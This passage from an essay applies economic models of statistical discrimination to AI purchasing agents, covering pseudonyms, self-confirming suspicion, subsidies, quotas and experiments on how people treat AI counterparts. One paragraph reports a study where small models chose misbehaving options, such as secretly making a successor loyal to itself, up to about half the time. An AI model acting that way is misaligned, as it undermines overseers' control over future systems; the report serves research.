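Taking information away can have the opposite effect. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Supporters hope the laws will give people with records a fair chance and reduce racial inequality, because black men are more likely to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect, and varied the applicants' race and whether they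 had a conviction.

Employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without one 63% more often than applicants with one. Before laws barred the question, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After the employers removed it, white applicants received 43% more. Black applicants with no convictions could no longer say so on the application, and Agan and Starr's preferred explanation is that employers guessed at records from race and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

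The study measured callbacks for fictitious applicants, not hiring, and it doesn't show that hiding information always widens a gap. Ban-the-box laws still serve a purpose, since people with old convictions need work too. But a rule that hides relevant facts and leaves the label visible can hurt the people in the distrusted group who have the best records.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A law that protected those people by forbidding shops to ask about them might lead shops to refuse agents altogether. A better rule would let the shop ask only for what it needs. The furniture seller needs to know that somebody will pay $1,000 in thirty days, and a bank could confirm that without giving the buyer's name or home address.

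Neither study involved AI counterparts, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The reasoning also applies to an AI purchasing agent that judges a sole trader by her two-line email.

### Newcomers and cheap names

A positive review can help only agents that have one, and every honest agent starts without a record and can't build one until somebody deals with it. A seller who knows nothing else about an agent must see 59 orders in a row go well to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its orders go wrong. For the chairs, where the limit is 20%, 14 in a row are enough.

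Distrust of newcomers can make sense even if most of them are honest. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained why in their 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet different partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some players leave and new ones arrive, and anyone can return under a new name. If established players treated newcomers as well as everyone else, a player could cheat, change its name and start again with no penalty. Cooperation can survive if newcomers put up with poor treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement in their model sustains significantly more cooperation when players sometimes make mistakes.

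Honest newcomers owe the dues too, and Friedman and Resnick treat this as the social cost of letting people change names freely. A cheat owes them again with each new name, while an honest player owes them only once.

Software can get a new name very easily. Chatterjee (2026) announced in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that any agent can get a temporary account and put a program online in seconds. This is useful for programmers, and nobody has to treat such an account as a reference. But a seller should give little weight to a clean record if the name is only a few hours old.

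Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for names. If a dishonest buyer can disappear with chairs worth $800, a new name would have to cost more than $800 to make the theft unprofitable. Such a fee comes to about $4 an order for an honest buyer that places 200 orders, but it would almost double the bill of a dental practice that wants four chairs once. A fee large enough to deter thieves would therefore also keep out small customers. A deposit is easier on honest buyers because they get it back.

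Website owners can increasingly charge for access. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare has announced wallets and optional identity for agents, and that paid access now extends to any caller. A charge of a few cents per visit might discourage a program from sending a million pointless requests, but it wouldn't discourage a thief.

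Another of Friedman and Resnick's solutions is a free name that its owner can never replace. Personhood credentials come close to this for humans, although a person could get one from each of several issuers. Software can't have an equivalent, because anyone can start another copy, so it makes more sense to attach the record to the principal. If the dental practice's payment history followed the practice, a bad payer couldn't hide its record by switching from Larkspur to another agent. An honest practice could also try a newly launched agent without losing its good record.

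Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* suggests that sites where a person has logged in or bought something could issue her access tokens that other sites would accept. This would help established customers most. Someone with no such history would have no site to issue her a token, whether or not she used an agent.

### Records that belong to someone else

A good record is worth money, so people have a reason to steal or buy one. Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network use leaked credentials. Many of these logins may come from rightful owners who haven't changed an old password, but a site can't tell from the password alone. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human did anything.

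When a business is sold honestly, its track record may pass to the new owner. Under Web Bot Auth, a site recognises an operator by the address where the operator publishes its keys, not by the key itself. Larkspur can therefore replace its keys regularly and still be recognised, but if it sold its domain, the new owner could publish a new key there and take over Larkspur's reputation. A seller that has had two years of good dealings with Larkspur would still see a valid signature from the same address.

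Even without a sale, Larkspur can change the model or instructions behind its agent and keep signing from the same address. A seller could ask operators to declare major changes and temporarily lower the agent's credit limit after each one, as a supplier might with a customer under new management.

### When a credential becomes a category rule

Requiring proof can exclude a category as surely as requiring a passport does, for example when the proof is too expensive for small operators. Suppose a shop accepts only agents with an annual security audit that costs $10,000. An operator that handles a million orders a year pays one cent per order, while one that handles 200 pays $50. The small operator may be equally careful, but it will probably leave the market or present its agent as an ordinary customer's browser.

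An organisation that grants credentials may also set conditions that have little to do with honesty. Cloudflare has separate programmes for verified bots, which a single company typically directs, and signed agents, which end users direct (Lee, *The age of agents*). Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* reports that an operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes an agent from the list if its traffic stops. Agent Community calls this both quality control and gatekeeping. A volume threshold helps Cloudflare gather enough evidence, but a niche agent that places ten careful orders a month may never qualify.

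Cloudflare uses track records. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* presents BotBase, a directory of both good and badly behaved bots, and says that bots that abuse trust will lose their verified status. This is fairer than a permanent badge, but it also gives one company considerable power over which bots can access other companies' websites, so it matters whether an operator can see the evidence against its agent and dispute it.

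Some people object to the whole direction. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central value of a free and open internet. She notes that tools for finding and preserving online material rely on crawling. Her case is strongest for reading public pages, where a stranger can do limited harm. A library's archive program shouldn't have to meet the same standard as a buyer asking for $1,000 of credit.

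Loosemore's diagram includes the rule "No signature, no entry." If it applied to every request from software, it would exclude honest agents that can't sign. It would miss many others, since he notes that an agent working inside the customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. The rule would then mainly affect agents that admit to being agents. His caps and confirmations avoid this problem because they apply to the action, whoever performs it.

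An AI purchasing agent with the same rule would turn away a carpenter who quotes by email. It can instead ask for two past customers' phone numbers to check whether she delivers, or offer to pay when the tables arrive.

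## How suspicion can bring about what it expects

The base rate of reliability among agents can depend on what shops expect of them. A developer who concludes that shops will refuse an agent anyway may spend less on making it reliable, and the shops' low opinion then turns out to be correct. Such a belief is self-confirming, meaning that it causes the behaviour that makes it true.

Kenneth Arrow noticed this possibility in 1973. Coate and Loury modeled it in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), with employers who choose which workers to put in demanding jobs. In their model, even when two groups of workers start out identical and employers' beliefs about both are correct, one group can end up less skilled and with fewer of the good jobs.

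### Two beliefs that both come true

The same model fits firms that place orders for customers, some using AI agents and others using human staff. Each firm first decides whether to pay for reliability, for example by testing its software, training its staff or having someone check large orders. It then meets a shop at random. The shop sees the firm's label (AI or human) and the result of a test, but not whether the firm has paid for reliability, and either accepts or refuses its orders. Reliability costs some firms more than others, but the distribution of costs is the same for both groups.

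In an invented example, acceptance is worth 1 to a firm, and the cost of being reliable is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 1. A reliable firm gets an unclear test result 60% of the time and otherwise passes. An unreliable one gets an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fails. Shops accept firms that pass and refuse firms that fail, so their only decision is whether to accept firms with unclear results.

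If shops accept unclear results, a reliable firm always gets in and an unreliable one gets in 20% of the time. Reliability is therefore worth 0.8, and 80% of firms pay for it. If shops refuse unclear results, a reliable firm gets in only the 40% of the time that it passes, and an unreliable one never does. Reliability is then worth 0.4, and 40% of firms pay.

Suppose a shop loses six times as much by accepting an unreliable firm as it gains by accepting a reliable one. By the break-even rule, it needs odds of at least 6 to 1 that the firm is reliable. An unclear result is three times as common among reliable firms as among unreliable ones, so it triples the odds. The shop should accept a firm with an unclear result only if the odds beforehand were at least 2 to 1, meaning at least two thirds of firms with that label are reliable. If 80% are, an unclear result leaves odds of 12 to 1 and the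 shop accepts. If 40% are, it leaves odds of 2 to 1 and the shop refuses.

| | Shops expect 80% to be reliable | Shops expect 40% to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear results | Accept | Refuse |
| Reliable firms that get in | 100% | 40% |
| Unreliable firms that get in | 20% | 0% |
| Firms that pay for reliability | 80% | 40% |
| Shop's average profit per firm it meets (a right acceptance earns 1) | 0.56 | 0.16 |

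Shops could trust human-run firms and be suspicious of AI-run firms, or the reverse, and their experience would support them either way. Correcting inaccurate statistics changed many offers in Bohren and colleagues' hiring experiment, but it would not help here because the suspicious shops' statistics are already accurate. Coate and Loury warn that people in this position may still mistakenly attribute the gap to the group's inherent limitations, when their own behaviour sustains it.

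Suspicion costs the shops money too, as the last row shows, whereas Phelps's traveller loses little by avoiding the hotel.

The result depends on how much a shop loses from a wrong acceptance compared with what it gains from a right one. If the loss were less than twice the gain, shops would accept unclear results even at 40%, and the suspicious belief would not last. If the loss were more than twelve times the gain, they would refuse unclear results even at 80%, and the trusting belief would not last.

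### Why nobody can end it alone

A shop that understood this still couldn't do much by itself. Firms don't know in advance which shop they will meet, so they respond to how shops behave on average. If a shop with 5% of the market began accepting unclear results from AI-run firms, the share of those firms that pay for reliability would rise from 40% to 42%, and the shop would lose money on the unclear cases. The new policy would pay for itself only if shops with two thirds of the market adopted it together.

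Coate and Loury note that an employer whose own workers respond to its standards could try different standards to find out whether its beliefs are valid. Amazon, unlike a small furniture seller, could run such an experiment, because a firm whose customers mostly shop on Amazon will care a great deal about its rules.

The firms can't end the suspicion one at a time either. A firm that could become reliable at a cost of 0.5 won't pay while reliability is worth only 0.4. If another 27% of AI-run firms paid, shops would start accepting unclear results, and this firm would come out 0.5 ahead instead of getting nothing. But its own decision hardly changes the average, so it waits for the others. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of problem in a 1996 paper on collective reputation. In his model, outsiders see only part of each member's record and judge the rest by the group's. New members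 of a group with a bad name have less reason to behave well, so the damage can outlast the people who caused it.

Firms take too little care because each firm shares the benefit of its care with every other firm that has the label. The problem is probably smaller for a model's name than for the label "AI agent". One company owns the name and profits when agents that use the model behave well, so it has a reason to set conditions for the firms that deploy them. Nobody owns the label "AI agent" or the label "human supplier".

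### Ratings and refusals that leave gaps

Suspicion can also sustain itself even when nobody becomes less reliable. In *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, Che, Kim and Zhong (2019) model an online market where sellers carry one of two labels and switch between good and bad over time, at the same rate under either label. Each seller has a good or bad rating, and a wrong rating can be corrected only when the seller makes a deal.

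Suppose sellers switch between good and bad once a year on average, and any deal corrects a wrong rating. If well-rated sellers with one label make 18 deals a year, 95% of them are good at any moment. If well-rated sellers with the other label make only 2, just 75% are good, because more of them have gone bad since their last deal without anyone noticing. A buyer choosing between two sellers with identical ratings then has a reason to prefer the first label, which keeps deals scarce for the second group.

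Past exclusion could start such a cycle, but in some versions of the model a small shift in buyers' attention is enough. The cycle occurs only in markets where buyers and sellers find each other easily and deals correct wrong ratings at a moderate speed. It also affects only well-rated sellers, because when buyers pay more attention to badly rated sellers with one label, the bad ratings become more accurate and buyers lose interest again.

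An AI purchasing agent could do this to people by placing most of its orders with AI-run suppliers. A carpenter's good rating would then rest on fewer recent jobs, and the agent would be right to trust that rating less. But buyers in the model see only the current rating. If a platform also showed the number and dates of recent deals, buyers would have much less to infer from the label.

Refusals leave an even bigger gap in the evidence, as in Komiyama and Noda's model of hiring. A shop's accounts show what it lost by accepting a bad agent but not what it lost by refusing a good one, so the shop can keep its belief about agents without really having confirmed it.

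How serious this is depends on which events a decision-maker notices. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can employ one of two workers at a time and thinks one is slightly more likely to be good. In some jobs only success stands out, such as a scientist's discovery. The firm tries its favourite first, loses a little confidence when no discovery comes, and soon treats the two alike. In other jobs only failure stands out, such as an airline pilot's emergency landing. Each uneventful day then improves the favourite's reputation, and the other worker may never get a chance.

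Shopping is more like flying, since people notice a fraudulent order for chairs but not a correct one. But a shop can usually serve both human and AI buyers, so the effect probably matters more when only one candidate can be chosen, as with an exclusive supply contract.

### Conventions about meaningless labels

Labels can also affect how people divide a gain, even if everybody is perfectly reliable. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young showed this with a computer model in 2001. Simulated players meet in pairs, and each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of a sum. If the two demands fit within the total, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The players remember what earlier opponents demanded and usually choose the best reply to those demands.

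A player who thinks the other will demand either 70% or an even split does better by asking for 30% if the chance of a 70% demand is above 40%. When Axtell and colleagues gave the players one of two meaningless tags, customs could develop in which players with one tag regularly took 70% when they met players with the other. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has extended such models, notably in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She shows that a smaller group often ends up with the worse share. Its members meet the larger group more often than the reverse, so they learn to accommodate it sooner.

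Proving that AI agents are reliable would not end a custom like this. A human supplier who expects AI purchasing agents to insist on the larger share does best by giving in, even if she knows that they always pay. Fear of other people's reactions can also sustain a custom. In a model by Pęski and Szentes that Onuchic describes, people turn down profitable partnerships with the other group because they expect members of their own group to refuse to partner with them afterwards.

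AI agents can pick up such customs by watching one another. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The copies shared out points for ten rounds, then each made a series of separate choices about how to divide ten points. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

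When agents could keep points for themselves, they favoured their own group by only about 2 points if the group labels had no history. Ten rounds of history added between 3.5 and 8 points to that gap on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism nearly vanished after a history of even splits, and it reversed on all fifteen models after a history in which the agent's own group had favoured the other side.

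OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it gave its own group 5.6 points more after reading an invented history in which each group favoured itself. Chen calls its usual fairness "self-fulfilling" because the model began with even splits and so had only even splits to copy.

Evidence about individuals could overcome the custom. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. This test hid the group labels, and showing them pushed some mid-sized models back towards their own group. A plainer version of the prompt removed the effect of past treatment on some of the weaker models. The study is good evidence that AI agents can pass on a custom about an arbitrary label, but it doesn't show that distrust makes an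 agent less reliable.

### Who responds when the counterpart is an AI

In Coate and Loury's model, a worker who keeps being refused may give up on training. However many shops refuse a shopping agent, its weights stay the same unless its developer retrains it, so for AI agents this response has to come mostly from the people behind them.

Operators fit the model best. They can decide this month whether to pay for testing, tighter spending limits or a person to review large orders, but they have little reason to do so if shops will refuse the agent anyway.

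Developers respond to suspicion more slowly, but their decisions affect every copy of a system. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, and developers who decide whether to make it safe. Suppose a developer earns 10 for each round in which a user uses its system, and making the system safe costs 2 a round. If users never adopt the system, a safe developer loses 2 a round and a careless one loses nothing. If users check and leave after one bad experience, a safe developer earns 80 over ten rounds and a careless one earns at most 10. If users adopt without checking, the safe developer still earns 80, but the careless one earns 100 unless it has to pay penalties.

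One stable outcome of the model is self-confirming suspicion, in which nobody adopts AI and developers make it unsafe. In another, everyone adopts unsafe AI, so replacing suspicion with blind trust does not ensure safety. Safe and widely used systems emerge when penalties for unsafe ones exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. These results come from a simplified model, not from data on actual developers.

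Developers may also pass suspicion on to language models by accident, because the models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about dangerous AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and varied only what their training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a well-behaved option and a misbehaving one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misbehaving option 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with extra documents about misbehaving AI and 9% with extra documents about well-behaved AI.

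The harmful effect was fragile. On scenarios that the extra documents didn't cover, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones cut misbehaviour from 40% to 6%. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with the extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, though bad examples added late in training had a more lasting effect. Gloomy writing about AI therefore looks like a weak cause of bad behaviour, at least in small models that answer two-option questions. The experiments didn't test how a model reacts when a shop turns it away.

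The agent can also respond to suspicion within a conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten matches and rarely defected first, but once a person had defected, it punished them for longer than humans did. Someone who defected first out of suspicion would therefore often have faced defection in return, and could easily have taken it as proof that the suspicion was justified.

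One exchange of messages before the match raised people's cooperation rate from 49% to 84%. But asking an agent for a deposit is much milder than defecting on it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents retaliate against ordinary precautions.

People may fit the original theory better than software does. If a sole trader keeps losing orders to AI-run suppliers, she may reasonably stop paying for faster delivery or better record-keeping, and the AI purchasing agents that expected her to be less reliable will then be right.

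Suspicion also gives firms a reason to hide that they use AI. In the worked example, a reliable AI-run firm's chance of getting in would rise from 40% to 100% if shops thought humans ran it. An unreliable firm's chance would rise only from 0% to 20%. Reliable firms therefore have the most to gain from hiding their use of AI, though they may have more scruples about it. A shop that catches a reliable firm hiding this will probably conclude that AI agents are deceptive, even though the firm would have handled its orders well. Muse's resemblance to an ordinary Chrome browser fits this pattern, but it doesn't show that fear of refusal was the reason.

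No published study appears to have followed the whole cycle with AI agents, from suspicion to lower spending on reliability to worse conduct. A good test would be for some shops, chosen at random, to relax their rules for AI-run firms that sell mainly through them. Researchers could then compare these firms with similar firms at the other shops on how much they spend on reliability and how many of their orders go wrong.

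The evidence about people is disputed too. Gu and Norman (2020), in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, report the objection that there is very little evidence of groups investing less in skills because employers distrust them. Some economists have argued that black Americans have stronger incentives than white Americans to acquire skills. But Gu and Norman also cite a 2017 study by Glover and colleagues, which found that minority cashiers in French grocery shops performed worse under more biased managers.

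### Trial deals and better tests

A small trial order is a good way to get missing evidence, but it helps much less when shops' suspicion has already made firms as unreliable as the shops believed. In the example, a shop that tries out AI-run firms will find that 40% of them are reliable, as it expected. Trials could break the cycle only if enough shops offered them, and promised to continue them for long enough, to make it worthwhile for firms to pay for reliability.

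Better tests reward firms that pay for reliability. Suppose a subsidised verification service cut unclear results among reliable firms from 60% to 20%. Reliability would then be worth 0.8 however shops treated unclear results, so 80% of firms would pay for it under either label. Suspicion would no longer sustain itself. The service would have to test how well the agent handles orders.

A smaller improvement might help less than hoped, since easier checks can at first increase reliance on labels, as they do for the boss in Echenique and Li's model.

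### Subsidies and quotas

A government or trade body could also pay for acceptance, and Coate and Loury find that it generally matters who gets the money. Suppose every AI-run firm receives a bonus of 0.5 when a shop accepts it. While shops remain suspicious, reliability is worth 0.6 to a firm, so 60% of firms pay to become reliable. That is below the two thirds needed for shops to start accepting unclear results, so the shops don't change, and the share falls back to 40% when the bonus ends. With a bonus of 0.7, 68% of firms pay and the shops begin accepting unclear results. Reliability is then worth paying for without the bonus, so the trade body can phase it out and 80% of firms stay reliable.

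Paying the shops is riskier. In the example, a subsidy between 1.33 and 6 for each AI-run firm they accept would also get them to accept firms with unclear results. But above 6, they would profit even from firms that fail the test, and no firm would have a reason to be reliable.

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tried subsidies of various sizes and durations for firms that hired workers from a disfavoured group. All the subsidies had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated discrimination. A harder test of a temporary programme is whether the gains last after the payments stop.

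A quota would make shops accept AI-run and human-run firms at the same rate. Coate and Loury prove that a quota is certain to close the gap in beliefs under some conditions, such as when the test reveals little about who has invested. Under others it can widen the gap, as it can in the worked example.

Shops accept 84% of human-run firms. To reach the same rate for AI-run firms, of which 40% are reliable, they must accept every firm with an unclear result and two thirds of those that fail. An AI-run firm can now usually get in without being reliable, so only 27% choose to be reliable. The shops then have to accept even more firms that fail, which lowers the share of reliable firms until it settles at 20%. The quota halves the share of reliable firms in the group it was meant to help and gives the shops better grounds for suspicion.

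Shops could instead meet the quota by refusing human-run firms with unclear results. A shop loses 6/13 on average with each such refusal, and thirteen times as much, 6, when it accepts a firm that failed. Shops therefore accept failures only if human-run firms outnumber AI-run ones by more than thirteen to one, so that fewer than one firm in fourteen is AI-run. This could well be true for a shop that has only begun to see AI agents.

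Quotas do better in later models. Echenique and Li find that a quota removes unequal treatment without leading the boss to favour people who made no effort. In Gu and Norman's model, workers have fixed skills and choose whether to hold out for a better job. A quota improves qualified people's chances of getting one if they belong to the disfavoured group, which gives them more reason to wait. A quota is most dangerous where a firm can stop paying for reliability and still be admitted.

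One rule that avoids this problem would require shops to treat the two labels alike when the test results are the same. In the example, if fewer than a third of firms are AI-run, shops would go on accepting unclear results from everyone, and the AI-run firms would become as reliable as the rest. If more than a third are AI-run, shops would start refusing them from everyone, and the human-run firms would become less reliable.

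Coate and Loury set this rule aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer saw. The rule may be easier to enforce when software makes the decision, since an inspector could run the same case again with only the label changed.

Some shops refuse every AI agent, whatever its test result. A bonus for acceptance is useless there, because no firm expects to collect it. Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only way to make progress in this case, despite its risks.

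## How labels change behaviour in experiments

Experimenters can test whether people are judging by averages or dislike AI by varying what people believe about a counterpart and what they know about it. If a label effect is only statistical discrimination, it should depend on beliefs about behaviour, so someone who expects an AI and a human to act alike should treat them alike. The effect should also shrink as people get more evidence about the individual, just as the gap between the two monitor buyers shrank once both had a good payment record.

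The exception to this diagnostic is that a gap can rationally persist if the same evidence is less reliable when it comes from one category, as with the forged bank letters. But if people treat an AI worse even though they expect the same conduct from it, or already know how it has behaved, averages don't explain the treatment.

### When the counterpart has already cooperated

The clearest test leaves no doubt about what the counterpart will do. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports a trust game with 403 participants in the United States. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

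The second player chooses only after the first has cooperated, so it no longer matters how reliable the first player seemed. Still, 75% of second players shared the points with a human and only 34% shared them with an AI. Their expectations had been similar before the first player's move, when 79% of those facing a human and 83% of those facing an AI predicted cooperation.

The result was similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where 49% of players cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the figures were 71% and 54%.

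People mostly treated the AI worse when they gained by it. To test whether people also just like beating machines, the researchers used the stag hunt, a game in which a player who defects on a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. People cooperated about as often with AI (80%) as with humans (86%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

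This fails the first part of the diagnostic, but it isn't taste-based discrimination in Becker's sense, because the players made money by it. They seem to have felt less obligation to an AI. That may have been reasonable, since the description they read didn't mention a person who would lose if the AI lost, as a shopping agent's principal would.

The effect also depends on where people live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, second players shared with a human 66% of the time and with an AI 56% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated with a human 41% of the time and with an AI 42% of the time. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at an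 average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

Karpus and colleagues' claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan is a little too strong, because with about a hundred people or fewer in each group, a ten-point gap could be real or due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. Beliefs about how AI behaves can't explain why Japanese second players treated the AI better than Americans did, since the Japanese players were somewhat less likely to expect cooperation from an AI than from a human (70% against 82%).

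People can cooperate with humans and AI agents at similar rates but have different motives for defecting. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI agents 49% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who defected on an AI were more likely to have expected it to cooperate, while those who defected on a human were more often protecting themselves.

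If people treat AI worse than humans mainly when they gain by it, the difference should disappear when they have nothing to gain. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, asked 500 Americans to judge whether a briefly shown set contained more or fewer dots than a given number. Each participant then saw the answer of another person or an AI and allocated resources to that counterpart, keeping nothing for themselves.

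Participants gave more to counterparts who had agreed with them, and agreement mattered about equally for humans and AIs. The researchers had predicted that people would be harder on an AI that disagreed. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it didn't predict their allocations. This is decent evidence against a strong, general dislike of AI. However, the scores measure how much a counterpart gained by agreeing, so they don't directly show whether AIs got less overall. The counterparts were also fictitious, and an AI has no obvious use for money.

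### When an AI decides for a real person

In commerce, an AI agent usually acts for somebody. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this arrangement in five online games played by 2,905 people. In each pair, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the two participants, who kept the winnings. Another 647 people tried to tell the AI's decisions from human ones, for a total sample of 3,552.

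In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten units of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. In the coordination game, both players pick a planet from a list of five and earn more if they pick the same one. The table shows average choices, and the last column gives the result of the diagnostic.

| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT | Could beliefs about the counterpart explain the gap? |
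|---|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | Yes, if people expect ChatGPT to return less |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | No, because the counterpart has already acted |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | Partly, since some people cooperate only if they expect cooperation |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | Yes |
| Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Yes, if ChatGPT's choice is harder to guess |
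| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Yes, if people expect ChatGPT to accept less |
| Lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 | No, because the offer is already known |

Most of these gaps could be statistical discrimination, and participants did rate the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They had good reason to hesitate before sending ChatGPT money in the trust game, because it often returned little. But it always cooperated in the stag hunt. A person who refused to cooperate with it earned 5 units instead of 8, and cut the payoff of the person ChatGPT was playing for from 8 to 1.

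The amount returned is the most informative row because it doesn't depend on beliefs about ChatGPT's reliability. People returned about 8% less when the AI had made the decision to trust them, even though a real person bore the loss. The effect was much smaller than in the American trust game. This may be partly because the AI was acting for a person, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

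Participants learned nothing about the results between games, so the experiment couldn't test whether evidence would have reduced the gaps. Earlier experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the loss. Letting people tailor ChatGPT to their preferences didn't either, perhaps because participants doubted that the tailored version represented anyone well.

In another condition, participants could hand decisions to ChatGPT, and their counterparts didn't know who had decided. The counterparts treated them no worse than known humans, scoring 0.71 on the researchers' index of how much a person's choices contribute to payoffs. When people knew whether ChatGPT was involved, they scored 0.71 towards humans and 0.63 towards the AI.

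If people were discriminating statistically, they would have judged strangers by the average, and their scores should have fallen between the other two. Participants in the secret condition delegated 41% of decisions, so a counterpart who weighted the two scores by the true odds would have scored about 0.68. The counterparts also expected a lot of delegation, yet they seem to have given strangers the benefit of the doubt.

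The experiment's design may have contributed to this. People who knew about the AI made two decisions for every game, one for a human and one for ChatGPT, while people who didn't know made only one. Seeing the options side by side may have encouraged those who knew to treat the two differently. People may not give groups the benefit of the doubt either, since they have contributed less to a common fund after learning that other members might consult an AI.

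Some people will pay to punish AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026) let participants give up money to destroy the earnings of others who had done a task with or without a language model. The more someone had relied on the model, the more participants punished them. The task was over, so the punishment couldn't protect anyone from a bad result. It might discourage future AI use, but discouraging AI use in general isn't the same as being cautious about a particular counterpart.

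Participants were also suspicious of claims they couldn't check. They punished people who only said they hadn't used a model more than people known not to have used one, so honest people without proof were punished more because others lied.

### When people can see how an AI behaves

The experiments described so far gave people little chance to learn. In Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut's *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026), 236 people each played ten rounds in a group of three humans and one program. The researchers labelled the program human in some groups and AI in others. It followed the same fixed strategies under both labels, so the study is close to a matched-pair test.

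In each round, a player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it.

The label made no detectable difference. Any effect on contributions was probably smaller than 5 tokens, according to a test the researchers added after planning the study. People responded mainly to how much the group had given in the previous round, as the diagnostic predicts when people have good evidence about behaviour.

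But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had contributed, and they couldn't withhold money from the AI without also withholding it from the two other humans. A shop that deals with one agent at a time can refuse an AI without also refusing other customers. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that label effects might return if players could see each member's contribution.

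The AI's conduct also matters in pairs, but people don't always reward better conduct. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with other people or with language models that were selfish, fair or always cooperative. The published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*, explains that participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds and exchanged messages before choosing. They knew whether each partner was a human or a machine.

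People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other humans, so knowing a partner was an AI didn't necessarily reduce cooperation. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, which is ordinary caution. They also cooperated less with the agents that always cooperated, which caution can't explain because those agents were the safest partners. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, as human players did. Someone who wants an AI agent to be treated well may therefore need to make it reliable without letting others exploit it.

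Conversation can also help. Anwar and Georgalos had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either GPT-5.2 or a human, chatting with their partner before every round. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI, though the difference was no longer clear in the last three matches. The most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move when playing a human and to cooperate whatever happened when playing the AI, although defections were too rare to separate the two strategies cleanly.

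GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had good evidence that they could trust it. However, the experiment can't show that talking removed a bias against AI, because nobody played a human without chatting. This group may not have had such a bias in the first place.

The stakes in all these games were low. A player who doesn't mind costing a machine $1.40 might behave quite differently over an $800 order, where a mistake is expensive and may damage a reputation.

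### AI agents and the opinions of their peers

Experiments on AI agents can apply the same diagnostic, with the added advantage that a researcher can run one model thousands of times and change a single word. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models give up correct answers under pressure from others. They used twelve models with downloadable weights and nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and comparing line lengths.

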